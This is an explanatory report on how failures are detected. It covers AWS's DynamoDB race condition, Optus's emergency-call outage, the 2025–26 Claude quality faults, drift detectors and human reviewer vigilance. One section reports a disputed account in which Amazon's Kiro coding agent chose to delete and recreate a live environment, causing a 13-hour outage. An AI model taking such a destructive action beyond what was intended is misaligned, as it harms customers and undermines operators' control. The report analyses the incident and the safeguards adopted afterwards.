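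These figures assume that the baseline is right and that each reading is independent of the one before. Real networks can break both assumptions. People make more calls in the evening, so a single baseline for the whole day would cause false alarms every night, and it works better to compare each hour with the same hour in previous weeks. A storm that disrupts calls for an hour raises 12 readings in a row, which the cumulative sum would register as a fault. Some systems recalculate the baseline from recent readings, but then a slow decline can become part of the baseline and raise no alarm. The next section covers a gradual loss of quality in an AI model.

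### How Amazon's address record became empty

Many of AWS's own services store information in DynamoDB, one of its databases. To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's address system, and receives the numerical addresses of machines that distribute the traffic. Software updates these records without anyone reviewing each change, because machines constantly join and leave the service.

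AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes two kinds of program that do this work. A planner monitors the machines and regularly produces a new plan listing which machines to use and how much traffic to send each. Updaters (AWS calls them "enactors") copy the latest plan into the address records. Three updaters run independently in separate groups of data centres, so the others can carry on if one fails.

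Before an updater starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through a list of addresses, which normally takes very little time. On 19 October 2025 one updater was unusually slow, and the following sequence emptied the database's main address record. (The plan numbers are invented.)

| Step | Slow updater | Fast updater | Plan in use at the main address |
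|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 | Has not started | 99 |
| 2 | Retries other addresses on its list | Applies plan 130 to every address | 130 |
| 3 | Writes plan 100 over plan 130 | Starts to delete old plans | 100 |
| 4 | Continues with its list | Deletes plan 100 because it is so old | None |

This fault is a *race condition*, in which the result depends on which of two programs acts first. The check in step 1 was correct at the time but out of date by step 3. If the slow updater had repeated the check immediately before each write, it would have found plan 130 in place and stopped. A small gap could still remain between the check and the write, so engineers usually combine the two into one operation that no other program can interrupt.

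A rule against deleting a plan in use would also have prevented the outage. Plan 100 was out of date, but many of its addresses would probably still have worked. Such a rule works like the limits in the cooling plants.

Deleting the active plan also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every updater from applying a newer plan. Having three updaters protects against one machine failing, but the same flaw affected all three. Engineers had to repair the record by hand.

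A random sample of earlier updates would almost certainly have shown nothing wrong, because the flaw caused errors only when there was both an unusual delay and an unlucky overlap. A better check would have been to deliberately slow down one updater in a test system and see whether the others could still keep the records correct.

### Fast discovery and slow recovery

The record became empty at 11.48 pm Pacific time, and new connections to the database failed at once. AWS says its engineers started investigating immediately, but doesn't say which alarm alerted them. They identified the address system as the source at 12.38 am, after 50 minutes, and restored the record at 2.25 am. All customers could connect again by 2.40 am, once their computers had discarded stored copies of the empty record.

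An alarm could hardly have shortened the delay by much, because most of it came after the engineers knew something was wrong. Any sensible threshold would detect a fall from normal service to no new connections.

By then the fault had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. Its management software must check in with every physical server every few minutes, and those checks relied on the database. Servers that missed the checks could not accept new virtual computers. When the database recovered, the software tried to re-register so many servers that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4.14 am engineers began to limit new work and restart parts of the management software, which cleared the queue by 5.28 am.

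The next problem came from the automatic health checks in AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. When a machine fails a check, this alarm system stops sending it traffic. Early that morning, the system put new machines into service before their network settings had reached them. Some health checks then failed even though the machines behind the load balancers were healthy. Machines dropped out of service when a check failed and returned when the next one succeeded.

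This switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks, which triggered an automatic *failover*. A failover moves traffic away from a whole group of data centres that appears to be failing. Suppose a shop's website receives 90 requests a second and can handle 40 in each of three groups. If a false alarm removes one group, the site can handle only 80, and one request in nine fails.

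Customers had connection errors from 5.30 am, and AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6.52 am, 82 minutes later. At 9.36 am engineers turned off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back into service and ended the errors.

The calculations for single alarms are misleading in such a case because the false alarms have a common cause. If five machines each wrongly failed one health check in 1,000, independently of the others, the chance of all five failing the same round of checks would be one in a thousand trillion. So when many machines fail their checks at the same moment, the failures almost certainly have a shared cause. It may be a real power cut or a fault in the checking system, and the failed checks alone may not be enough to tell which.

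AWS said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks trigger a failover. With a limit of 10 percent, the shop in the example could still handle 108 requests a second and would lose none. In a real power cut, the same limit would leave some traffic going to machines without power. Engineers therefore have to weigh the risk of removing working machines against the risk of sending traffic to failed ones, as they weigh two kinds of error when setting an alarm threshold.

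A fallback in AWS's customer-support system failed for a different reason. The system was built to bypass an account-information service if it gave no successful response. During the outage, that service returned invalid information instead. The fallback did not check for this, so the support system locked out legitimate customers until 2.40 am.

The whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours, though some data-analysis customers waited until the following morning for service to recover. AWS turned off the planner and updaters worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It also said it would test the procedure for re-registering servers and limit incoming work more tightly as a queue grows.

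### How emergency calls failed at Optus

A month earlier, Optus had a failure that was much harder to detect. Its contractor Nokia was upgrading 18 firewalls, devices that filter network traffic. The first 15 upgrades went well, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a software engineer's commentary on Kerry Schott's independent review for Optus's board.

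The sixteenth firewall was at an exchange in South Australia. TelSoc's *News and Events*, which reprints trade-press coverage of the review, reports that none of the six previous upgrades to this type of firewall had involved taking equipment out of service. An Optus engineer decided to take it out of service this time as a precaution. That would have been safe if somebody had first redirected the traffic, but Nokia chose a 2022 procedure that did not include this step, and three Nokia reviewers missed the omission. Nokia also classified the work as having "no impact", so the work did not get a deeper engineering review.

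Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, Nokia shut off a gateway that carried calls from South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. Ordinary calls failed briefly until phones registered with other gateways. Each call to Triple Zero (000), Australia's emergency number, needed a new registration. When the gateway did not answer, each phone had to determine whether to try another gateway, another company's network or another type of signal.

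Phones are supposed to use any available network for an emergency call. Optus's network abandoned each attempt after only 10 seconds, while the limit on other Australian networks was between 150 and 600 seconds. Optus had shortened its limit from 600 seconds so that some Google phones, which could not reconnect after a failed emergency call, could retry sooner. During the outage, the shorter limit seems to have made phones less likely to reach another network. Some phones also searched for a 3G signal, although Australia's 3G networks had closed.

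Of 605 callers, 84 got through by another route within Optus and 66 through a competitor's network. The other 455 (75 percent) did not get through. Even successful calls often took 40 to 60 seconds to connect, and Schott doubted that people in an emergency would wait that long in silence. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that Optus first linked four deaths to the failure, but police later told the company only two were connected.

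### The warnings that people dismissed

Two days after the outage, Optus told the government that national call volumes had looked normal and that no alarm had alerted it to the failed emergency calls, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *FOI 26-090*. But the review later found that the monitoring had raised one alert within minutes of the start of work and another about half an hour later.

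Nokia's engineers assumed that the upgrade itself had caused the first alert. Optus opened an incident after the second alert and asked Nokia whether the upgrade was responsible, but nobody investigated further. Engineers who checked the work afterwards also missed the rising rate of failed calls.

Schott found it "astounding" that staff could overlook alerts because work was under way. Surfing Complexity objects that the review never asks why this seemed reasonable at the time. Suppose 90 upgrades in 100 set off a harmless alert and one causes a real fault that also sets one off. An engineer who assumes that every alert is harmless will be right 99 percent of the time. This explains the behaviour better than carelessness does. But a test call to Triple Zero takes about a minute, and the possible harm was severe, so the review is right that somebody should have checked. (People also respond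 worse when they receive too many alarms, as the section on human reviewers describes.)

Before they start work, engineers can reduce this ambiguity by listing the alerts they expect. Any alert not on the list then needs investigation, as does an expected alert that continues after the work should have finished.

The next warnings came between 10.13 am and 2.11 pm, when five customers told Optus that they could not reach Triple Zero. One of them asked for advice about buying a new phone. Call-centre staff followed a script about immediate danger and passed none of these reports to the network engineers.

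Optus did not test emergency calls until South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1.31 pm. It declared a major incident at 1.51 pm and told Nokia to reopen the gateway at 2.20 pm. Service returned within minutes. The failure had gone undiscovered for more than 13 hours, though it took less than an hour to repair.

Without the ambulance service's call, the gateway might have stayed shut for a whole day, because Nokia had split the job across two nights and planned to do the firewall upgrade itself after midnight on 19 September.

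Optus then underestimated the damage. In an email sent at 2.52 pm that day, Optus (2025) put the number of affected calls at 10. The government learned the full impact only the next afternoon, according to the communications department's evidence to a Senate inquiry (DITRDCSA, *Opening Statement*). Since Optus could later count the 605 callers, it had the records it needed but had not yet analysed them.

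### What the national totals concealed

Optus monitored emergency calls as a national total, which can hide a serious fault in one place. Suppose the phone network with 200 failed calls every five minutes has ten regions that contribute equally to that total and vary independently. Each region averages 20 failures, with a standard deviation of about 6.3. A fault in one region doubles its failures to 40.

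The national figure rises by only one standard deviation, to 220, so an alarm set at three standard deviations takes 44 readings on average to detect the fault. The same fault shifts the region's own figure by more than three standard deviations, and a regional alarm goes off after about two readings. Ten regional alarms produce ten times as many false alarms as one national alarm. But even if engineers raise the regional thresholds enough to offset the extra false alarms, a regional alarm detects the fault after about three readings, or 16 minutes, compared with 3 hours and 40 minutes for the national alarm.

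Telstra, the competing phone company that answers all Triple Zero calls before passing them to the emergency services, didn't notice the outage either. The company says in iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* that it answers about 32,000 calls a day and that the drop in calls was within normal variation. It also saw no unusual rise in calls from Optus phones using other networks, because there were only 66 in 14 hours.

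The arithmetic supports Telstra. At its average rate, Telstra would expect about 1,330 calls an hour. The roughly 455 missing calls over 14 hours come to about 33 an hour, which is less than the 37 or so by which the hourly count typically varies by chance. A cumulative-sum test on hourly calls would have taken about 13 hours to detect the fall, roughly as long as the ambulance service took to contact Optus. In practice the test would have been slower or less reliable, because emergency calls also vary with the weather, the time of day and the day of the week.

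The share of calls that fail is a much better measure than the number that arrive. If 1 percent of emergency calls normally fail, the chance that at least three of the next four fail is about 1 in 250,000. During the outage, an average of one person tried to call every 83 seconds. Even if calls came at a fifth of that rate in the middle of the night, four people would have tried within half an hour. An alarm on the failure rate at each gateway would therefore probably have gone off before 1 am.

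A state-by-state alarm would also have worked well, though it would have shown the failure a little less clearly if some calls in the state went through healthy gateways. According to Vercoe's *Optus criticised for failures in fatal emergency call outage*, the review found that automated safeguards, which Optus lacked, should have caught the failure within minutes.

Smaller groups are better only up to a point. In a town where two people a day call Triple Zero, engineers would have to wait two days for four calls. A fault affecting only one phone model in that town could last for weeks before engineers could see it in the figures.

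### Test calls and the changes since

Test calls avoid this problem because engineers don't have to wait for a real emergency. They also provide ground truth, since the caller knows whether the call should connect. The simulated-frequency test for grid batteries works in much the same way.

iTnews' *Optus takes on 450 staff to address triple zero crisis* lists several checks that Optus introduced after the outage. Optus now monitors emergency-call volumes and failure rates around the clock and makes manual test calls in every state and territory each day. Engineers must confirm that emergency calls work before and after any network change, and call-centre staff must immediately pass on every report of a failed emergency call.

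The test after each change is probably the most valuable of these for a fault like September's. A single test call might have misled the engineers, because a quarter of callers still got through. If test phones behaved like callers' phones, there would have been a 98 percent chance that at least one of three test calls failed.

Daily tests are a useful backup for faults that do not follow a planned change, but a fault that starts at a random time would stay hidden for 12 hours on average. Automatic calls every five minutes in all eight states and territories would cut that delay to a few minutes. They would also add 2,304 calls a day, or 7 percent of what Telstra answers now, so a machine would have to answer them. Surfing Complexity notes that the current rules tell phone companies to minimise calls that are not genuine, and regulators would need to reconcile those rules with more testing.

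The government has also planned compulsory tests of phones and networks every six months, according to DITRDCSA. The tests can reveal phones that fail to switch networks, a weakness that may exist for years. They cannot replace alarms, because a six-monthly test has about a 0.3 percent chance of falling within a 14-hour outage.

Optus has since had at least one more failure. Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026) reports the company's claim that it responded "immediately" to the fault. If that is true, Optus did far better than in 2025, but the useful figure would be the time from the first blocked call to the first alarm.

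The communications regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus to court in July over the September 2025 outage. It alleges 1,005 breaches of the duties to give callers access to Triple Zero and carry their calls, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000. Optus and related companies had already paid more than A$12 million for emergency-call breaches during a November 2023 outage. In September 2026 a Senate inquiry urged the government to consider taking over the emergency-call service from Telstra and running it itself, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*. A public operator that watched only national totals would also have missed the 2025 outage, as Telstra did.

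### A disputed outage involving an AI agent

AWS had another outage in December 2025, and this one did involve AI. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that the outage mainly affected China.

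Amazon disputes this account and blames user error: a role had the wrong access permissions. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions. It adds that the same mistake could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption.

Amazon doesn't deny that engineers were using an AI tool, but told reporters that the tool's involvement was a "coincidence". The two accounts could both be true, since the agent may have chosen to delete the environment and been able to because its permissions were wrong. An engineer with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, but might have been less likely to see deletion as a good way to make a small change.

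The lack of customer complaints is weak evidence that the outage was short. Many companies check their cloud costs only weekly or monthly, so they could easily miss a 13-hour gap. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" but does not give its length.

Amazon responded by requiring a second person's approval for access to live systems, among other safeguards. This is a gate, as defined earlier, and it suits the problem better than another alarm would, because an alarm could have gone off seconds after the deletion and still left engineers with hours of rebuilding. Requiring approval is also practical if it applies only to the few commands that delete something, much as cooling-plant operators could approve only chiller starts and stops. Software could also check, at the moment of deletion, that the item is not in use. That check would also have stopped AWS's address-record program in October.

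The newspaper reported a second incident involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent work without intervention. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false". The disagreement may depend partly on whether the incident affected AWS's customers or another part of Amazon, but the public evidence doesn't resolve it.

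Amazon published another rebuttal in March 2026, after the Financial Times linked AI-written code to outages of its shopping site. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. In that incident, Amazon's systems let an engineering team's mistake affect more of the site than it should have. Amazon has therefore confirmed only that engineers were using AI when something went wrong, not that AI caused it.

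Engineers in these reports used AI tools for particular jobs. None of the reports describes an agent running a whole network by itself, so they are weak evidence of how often such an agent would cause an outage. Amazon could largely settle the December dispute by publishing its internal review, including the commands the agent issued, its permissions and what the engineers had approved.

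## Claude in August and September 2025: a gradual loss of quality

Phone network operators can count failed calls, but a faulty language model usually still answers, so somebody has to judge whether the answer is worse than it should be. In August and September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of some answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Users started complaining early in August, but the oldest fault lasted until 4 September. The main source is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

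When someone sends Claude a message, a load balancer picks the server that answers it, and nobody looks at the choice. The servers use three types of chip (Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium), and Anthropic aims for the same quality on all of them. A learned model writes the answers, but the routing appears to be ordinary automation.

### Three overlapping faults

The routing fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words), a feature Anthropic had not yet released. Users got worse answers from these servers.

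A wrong setting on TPU servers caused the corruption fault by sometimes giving a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, affected how Claude picks each token. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks at random among the most likely ones. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find these, which should have made mistakes only among unlikely tokens. Because of the bug, this method sometimes dropped the most likely token. After "The capital of France is", for instance, the software might drop "Paris" and choose from the remaining tokens. A patch from December 2024 had hidden the bug, and engineers removed the patch in August because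 they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Published share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Routing fault begins; some users complain early that month | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 |
| 25 August | Corruption fault begins | None |
| 25 or 26 August | Compiler fault begins | None |
| 29 August | Routine load-balancing change worsens the routing fault; complaints jump | Rising |
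| 31 August | Worst hour of the routing fault | 16% of Sonnet 4 |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the change behind the corruption fault | None |
| 4 September | Anthropic corrects the routing and reverses the compiler-related change for Haiku 3.5 | None |
| 12 September | Anthropic reverses that change for Opus 3 and announces that it has found all the causes | None |
| 16–18 September | Routing correction reaches the remaining servers | None |

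Anthropic began to investigate in late August, about three weeks after the first complaints. It doesn't give the day it found each cause. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public status log, dates the end of the compiler fault on Haiku 3.5 to 5 September, a day later than the postmortem does. By either date, the fault lasted about ten days on that model, less than the "almost two weeks" in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

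Anthropic noticed trouble with its Opus 4.1 model sooner. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice in which the company blamed a server-software update for 56.5 hours of lower quality, ending early on 28 August. The dates match those of the corruption fault, but that fault continued on Sonnet 4 for another five days.

The routing fault affected users unevenly because once a message went to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. Suppose 1,000 people each send 20 messages, and 0.8 percent of the messages (160) go to the wrong server. If the software chose a server separately for every message, about 148 people would get at least one bad answer, usually only one. If each conversation stayed on one server, eight people would get 20 bad answers each and the rest would get none.

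About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. On Google's cloud service, fewer than four in a million Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Two customers could therefore truthfully report opposite experiences with the same model.

### Why the usual checks missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks (standard sets of questions), safety tests and performance measurements. Engineers also try the model, and a small group of users gets the change first. Anthropic says its tests did not detect the loss of quality that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A model that writes a faulty line of code may run it, see the error and correct it. The test then records a pass, even though the correction would have made a user wait longer.

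The company has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service, to catch faults like the routing one. Tests sent straight to a correctly configured server can't detect that the load balancer is sending customers' questions to other servers.

The compiler fault was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result. But correctness was unusually easy to define, because a list's largest number is not a matter of opinion, as the quality of an essay can be. InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, criticizing the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time. The criticism seems fair, since a program could have compared the fast method with an exact one on millions of lists. It would also have had to vary the batch size, the number of requests handled together,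 because the bug appeared only at some sizes. Anthropic now uses an exact method and accepts a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users have not reported, which made the bad answers hard to examine. The complaints seemed contradictory, since each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware. There was also some reason to doubt them, because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison notes. In April 2024 Jason Clinton of Anthropic answered earlier complaints, in a comment Willison quotes, by explaining that the model file never changes: "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen." In August 2025 the software around the model file changed, though the file presumably did not.

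When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Counting complaints by server type could have helped without anyone reading a conversation. Suppose users send a million requests a day and mark 1 percent of normal answers as bad, but 3 percent of misrouted ones. With 8,000 misrouted requests, the daily total rises from 10,000 bad marks to 10,160, which is easy to mistake for chance. Among the misrouted requests alone, the count is 240 instead of the expected 80, which is far too large a difference to be chance. (On the daily total, the cumulative-sum test used for network alarms would need about five days, and longer if complaints also vary for other reasons.)

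### How large a test would have to be

By the formula used for the parcels, a reviewer who could recognise every misrouted answer would need to check 373 requests sent through the live load balancer for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Benchmarks are much less sensitive, because a good model also fails some questions and a faulty one passes some.

Suppose Claude normally passes 80 percent of a benchmark's questions, and misrouted requests pass 40 percent. If 0.8 percent of requests go astray, the overall score drops by 0.8 percent of 40 points, or 0.32 points. In a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, four times as much. If p is the normal pass rate and d is the drop, the number of questions needed is roughly:

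n = 3.29² × p × (1 − p) / d²

The factor 3.29 gives a 95 percent chance of noticing the drop and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, assuming Anthropic knows the normal score exactly. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.0032, the test needs about 170,000 questions. Even if every misrouted request failed, it would need about 42,000. In the worst hour, when 16 percent of requests were misrouted, about 420 questions would have been enough.

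Testing each group of servers separately takes far fewer questions. Sending about 30 questions to the ordinary servers and 30 to the long-input servers would usually reveal a drop from 80 to 40 percent. Engineers don't know in advance which group has a fault, but they could cover 30 combinations of model, chip and configuration with about 900 questions, or somewhat more to limit false alarms. Regional alarms would have helped Optus for the same reason.

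### Causes of drift, and outcomes that arrive late

Drift can come from changed software, as it did here, from changed inputs, or from a changed relationship between the inputs and the right answer. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* uses the common names for the last two, *data drift* and *concept drift*. If a new treatment saves more patients, for example, concept drift will make a model trained on older records overestimate the risk of death, even though the patients' ages and test results look the same as before.

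In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied how changes in input data affect an AI model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They simulated its use on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When the number of certain blood tests changed at one hospital, the model's ability to rank patients with respiratory disease by risk fell by 0.12, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But they detected no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive heart test, so not every change in equipment matters.

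Comparing predictions with outcomes is the obvious way to detect any kind of drift, but this hospital model's outcomes can take two weeks to arrive. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured the effect of such delays in a simulated classifier whose precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. With immediate outcomes, an alarm on precision went off soon after the decline began. A one-week delay postponed the alarm by several time steps of 1.7 days each. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes according to the paper, the alarm never went off before the simulation ended. Monitors that needed no outcomes gave no reliable signal either.

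Even when outcomes are known quickly, a loss of quality may take time to detect. *DriftGuard* (2026) reports that a detector based on forecasting errors, tested on supply-chain forecasts, found 92 percent of the drift but took 12 days to distinguish it from normal variation.

### How well drift detectors work

Engineers who can't wait for outcomes often watch for changes in the inputs instead. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common drift detectors for 30 simulated days on census data that had not changed. With 50 records a day, the population stability index, which is popular in industry, raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records, it did so on 1.6 days on average. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares how two sets of values are distributed, raised false alarms on an average of 0.2 days with 200 records. When drift was present, the test detected it on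 up to 90 percent of days. Another detector had few false alarms but missed nearly all the drift.

A drift alarm may correctly detect a change that doesn't matter. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) changed the internal numbers that chest X-ray classifiers calculate from each image, without changing the final outputs. A monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while one on the outputs raised none. A hospital that retrained its classifier in response to these alarms would have gained nothing.

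For deployed language models, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, provide some of the best evidence. They sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 online services from ten providers, over more than four months. Each service returned one token and the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared averages over successive windows of 24 requests:

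S = the average, over all tokens, of |mean in one window − mean in the next|

If a token's average log probability goes from −1.2 to −2.6, its probability has fallen from about 30 to 7 percent, and it contributes 1.4 to this average. The researchers counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 services.

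Nobody outside the companies knows how many of these were real. Two providers declined to give details, and two others did not reply. The researchers therefore measured accuracy on deliberately altered copies of five open models. They scored each method on the same scale as the hospital model, which gives the chance that a changed model looks more suspicious than an unchanged one, not the share of changes found. Their own method scored 0.915 and cost 14 cents a year for hourly checks. Repeating a mathematics quiz scored 0.878 and cost $332, and comparing longer answers scored 0.670 and cost $146. The uncertainty ranges for the two best methods overlap widely, so the saving is much clearer than the gain in accuracy.

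Only 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach return these probabilities. A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by using prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model can change which one it outputs. This method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 services, it found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model.

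The follow-up cites the Claude faults as a reason for such monitoring, but its method would probably have missed the routing fault in early August. That fault sent 0.8 percent of requests to the wrong servers, so a check of 15 requests had only an 11 percent chance of including a misrouted one. Even then, one odd reply out of 15 would look like noise. The method is better suited to changes that affect every request.

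### Whether detection was faster in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces a similar loss of quality that spring to three changes in Claude Code and related products. First, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. Second, it meant to clear old reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Third, it added an instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages, which made Claude's code worse.

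| Fault or change | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, 2025 | 5 August–4 September | 30 |
| Corruption, 2025 | 25 August–2 September | 8 |
| Compiler, 2025 (until reversal for Opus 3) | 25 August–12 September | 18 |
| Less reasoning, 2026 | 4 March–7 April | 34 |
| Lost reasoning, 2026 | 26 March–10 April | 15 |
| Length limit, 2026 | 16–20 April | 4 |

Correction was hardly faster in 2026, taking about 18 days on average compared with 19 in 2025. Anthropic started to investigate sooner, in early March, when the first change was at most about a week old. But lowering the reasoning was a deliberate decision, and the delay in correcting it was mostly the time Anthropic took to accept that users disliked it. The fairest comparison is probably between the two accidental bugs that each began with a single change, routing in 2025 and lost reasoning in 2026. The correction time halved from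 30 days to 15, but two bugs are too few to establish a trend.

Users again noticed problems before tests detected them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes widely differing symptoms, and Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The lost-reasoning bug had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of test. Anthropic took more than a week to find its cause, partly because an unrelated change hid the bug in most of the sessions where engineers tried to reproduce it.

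The continuous tests promised in 2025 would not necessarily have caught these faults. Anthropic says the underlying service for developers was unaffected, so a test run directly on the model would have bypassed the faulty product. The company now wants more of its staff to use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks without seeing a loss, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. If that means a fall from 80 to 77 percent, detecting it reliably would take about 1,900 questions by the formula above, even though the instruction affected every request. Anthropic plans to run broader tests on every such instruction and to introduce risky changes gradually, which also lets engineers compare complaints about the old and new versions on the same day.

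## Human reviewers: attention when faults are rare

The bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning in spring 2026 got past human code reviewers as well as automated tests. Careful people miss faults for reasons psychologists have studied since the 1940s. They find fewer when they have been watching for a long time, when faults are rare, and when the automation they supervise is usually right. Someone who checks unseen AI decisions often works under all three conditions.

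### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained but missed more submarines the longer they watched. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

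In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a test Mackworth devised, in which a pointer moved around a blank dial one step per second and skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes. People had to report each skip. Some watched for one or two hours without a pause, while others watched for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. People who took the break recovered completely.

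In another version, people got a phone call after an hour urging them to try harder, and they immediately detected more skips. The interruption probably mattered more than the advice. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, while a phone call, a break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline.

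Researchers still disagree about what declines. A tired watcher may be worse at telling faults from sound cases, or may need more evidence before reporting anything. A measure called *sensitivity*, written d′, separates the two:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose a reviewer finds 80 percent of faults and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound cases. Sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. An hour later the reviewer finds only 60 percent of faults but wrongly flags only 3 percent of sound cases, so sensitivity is 0.25 + 1.88, still about 2.1. The reviewer has become more reluctant to flag cases, and feedback might help. If false alarms had stayed at 10 percent, sensitivity would have fallen to about 1.5, and a rest would be the more obvious remedy.

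Most studies in the 1960s and 1970s found that people grew more reluctant to report a signal the longer they watched. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from everything else, usually fell too. Klein and Feltmate describe recent challenges to the 1995 result. One is that people in these experiments raise very few false alarms, which makes sensitivity hard to measure. Another is that some watchers may stop looking for a while.

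The decline does not occur in every task. In some experiments, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though their detection was far from perfect throughout. Mackworth's skips lasted only a moment, whereas a medical scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. A stored decision does too. For people who review logs, the rarity of faults is probably a bigger problem than the decline.

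### Missing what rarely appears

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images, somewhat like luggage X-rays, for a target object. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe's explanation was that people learn to stop searching sooner when they see one image after another without a target. Researchers have since found the same effect in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and other targets, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

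Fleck and Mitroff proposed a different explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They had 20 people look for a tool among up to 18 everyday objects, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. As tools became rarer, misses rose from 10 to 31 percent without the key but only from 4 to 10 percent with it, so many people had apparently noticed the tool just after answering "absent". Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity makes no difference when people can correct themselves. That conclusion is too strong. With ten people in each group, the rise from 4 to 10 percent could be real but too small for the test to confirm.

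Haste is also less likely to explain errors in slow, careful work. People in this experiment answered in under three seconds on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. A 2003 laboratory study found that rarity had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. But *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a later test in which researchers added 50 scans with cancer and 50 normal ones to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers during routine screening, compared with 12 percent when six radiologists read the same scans in a separate session. The readers in that session knew they were in a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

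One type of fault can be extremely rare even when faults in general are not. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of a luggage-screening game, who looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. The last row of this table shows the results, as given in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

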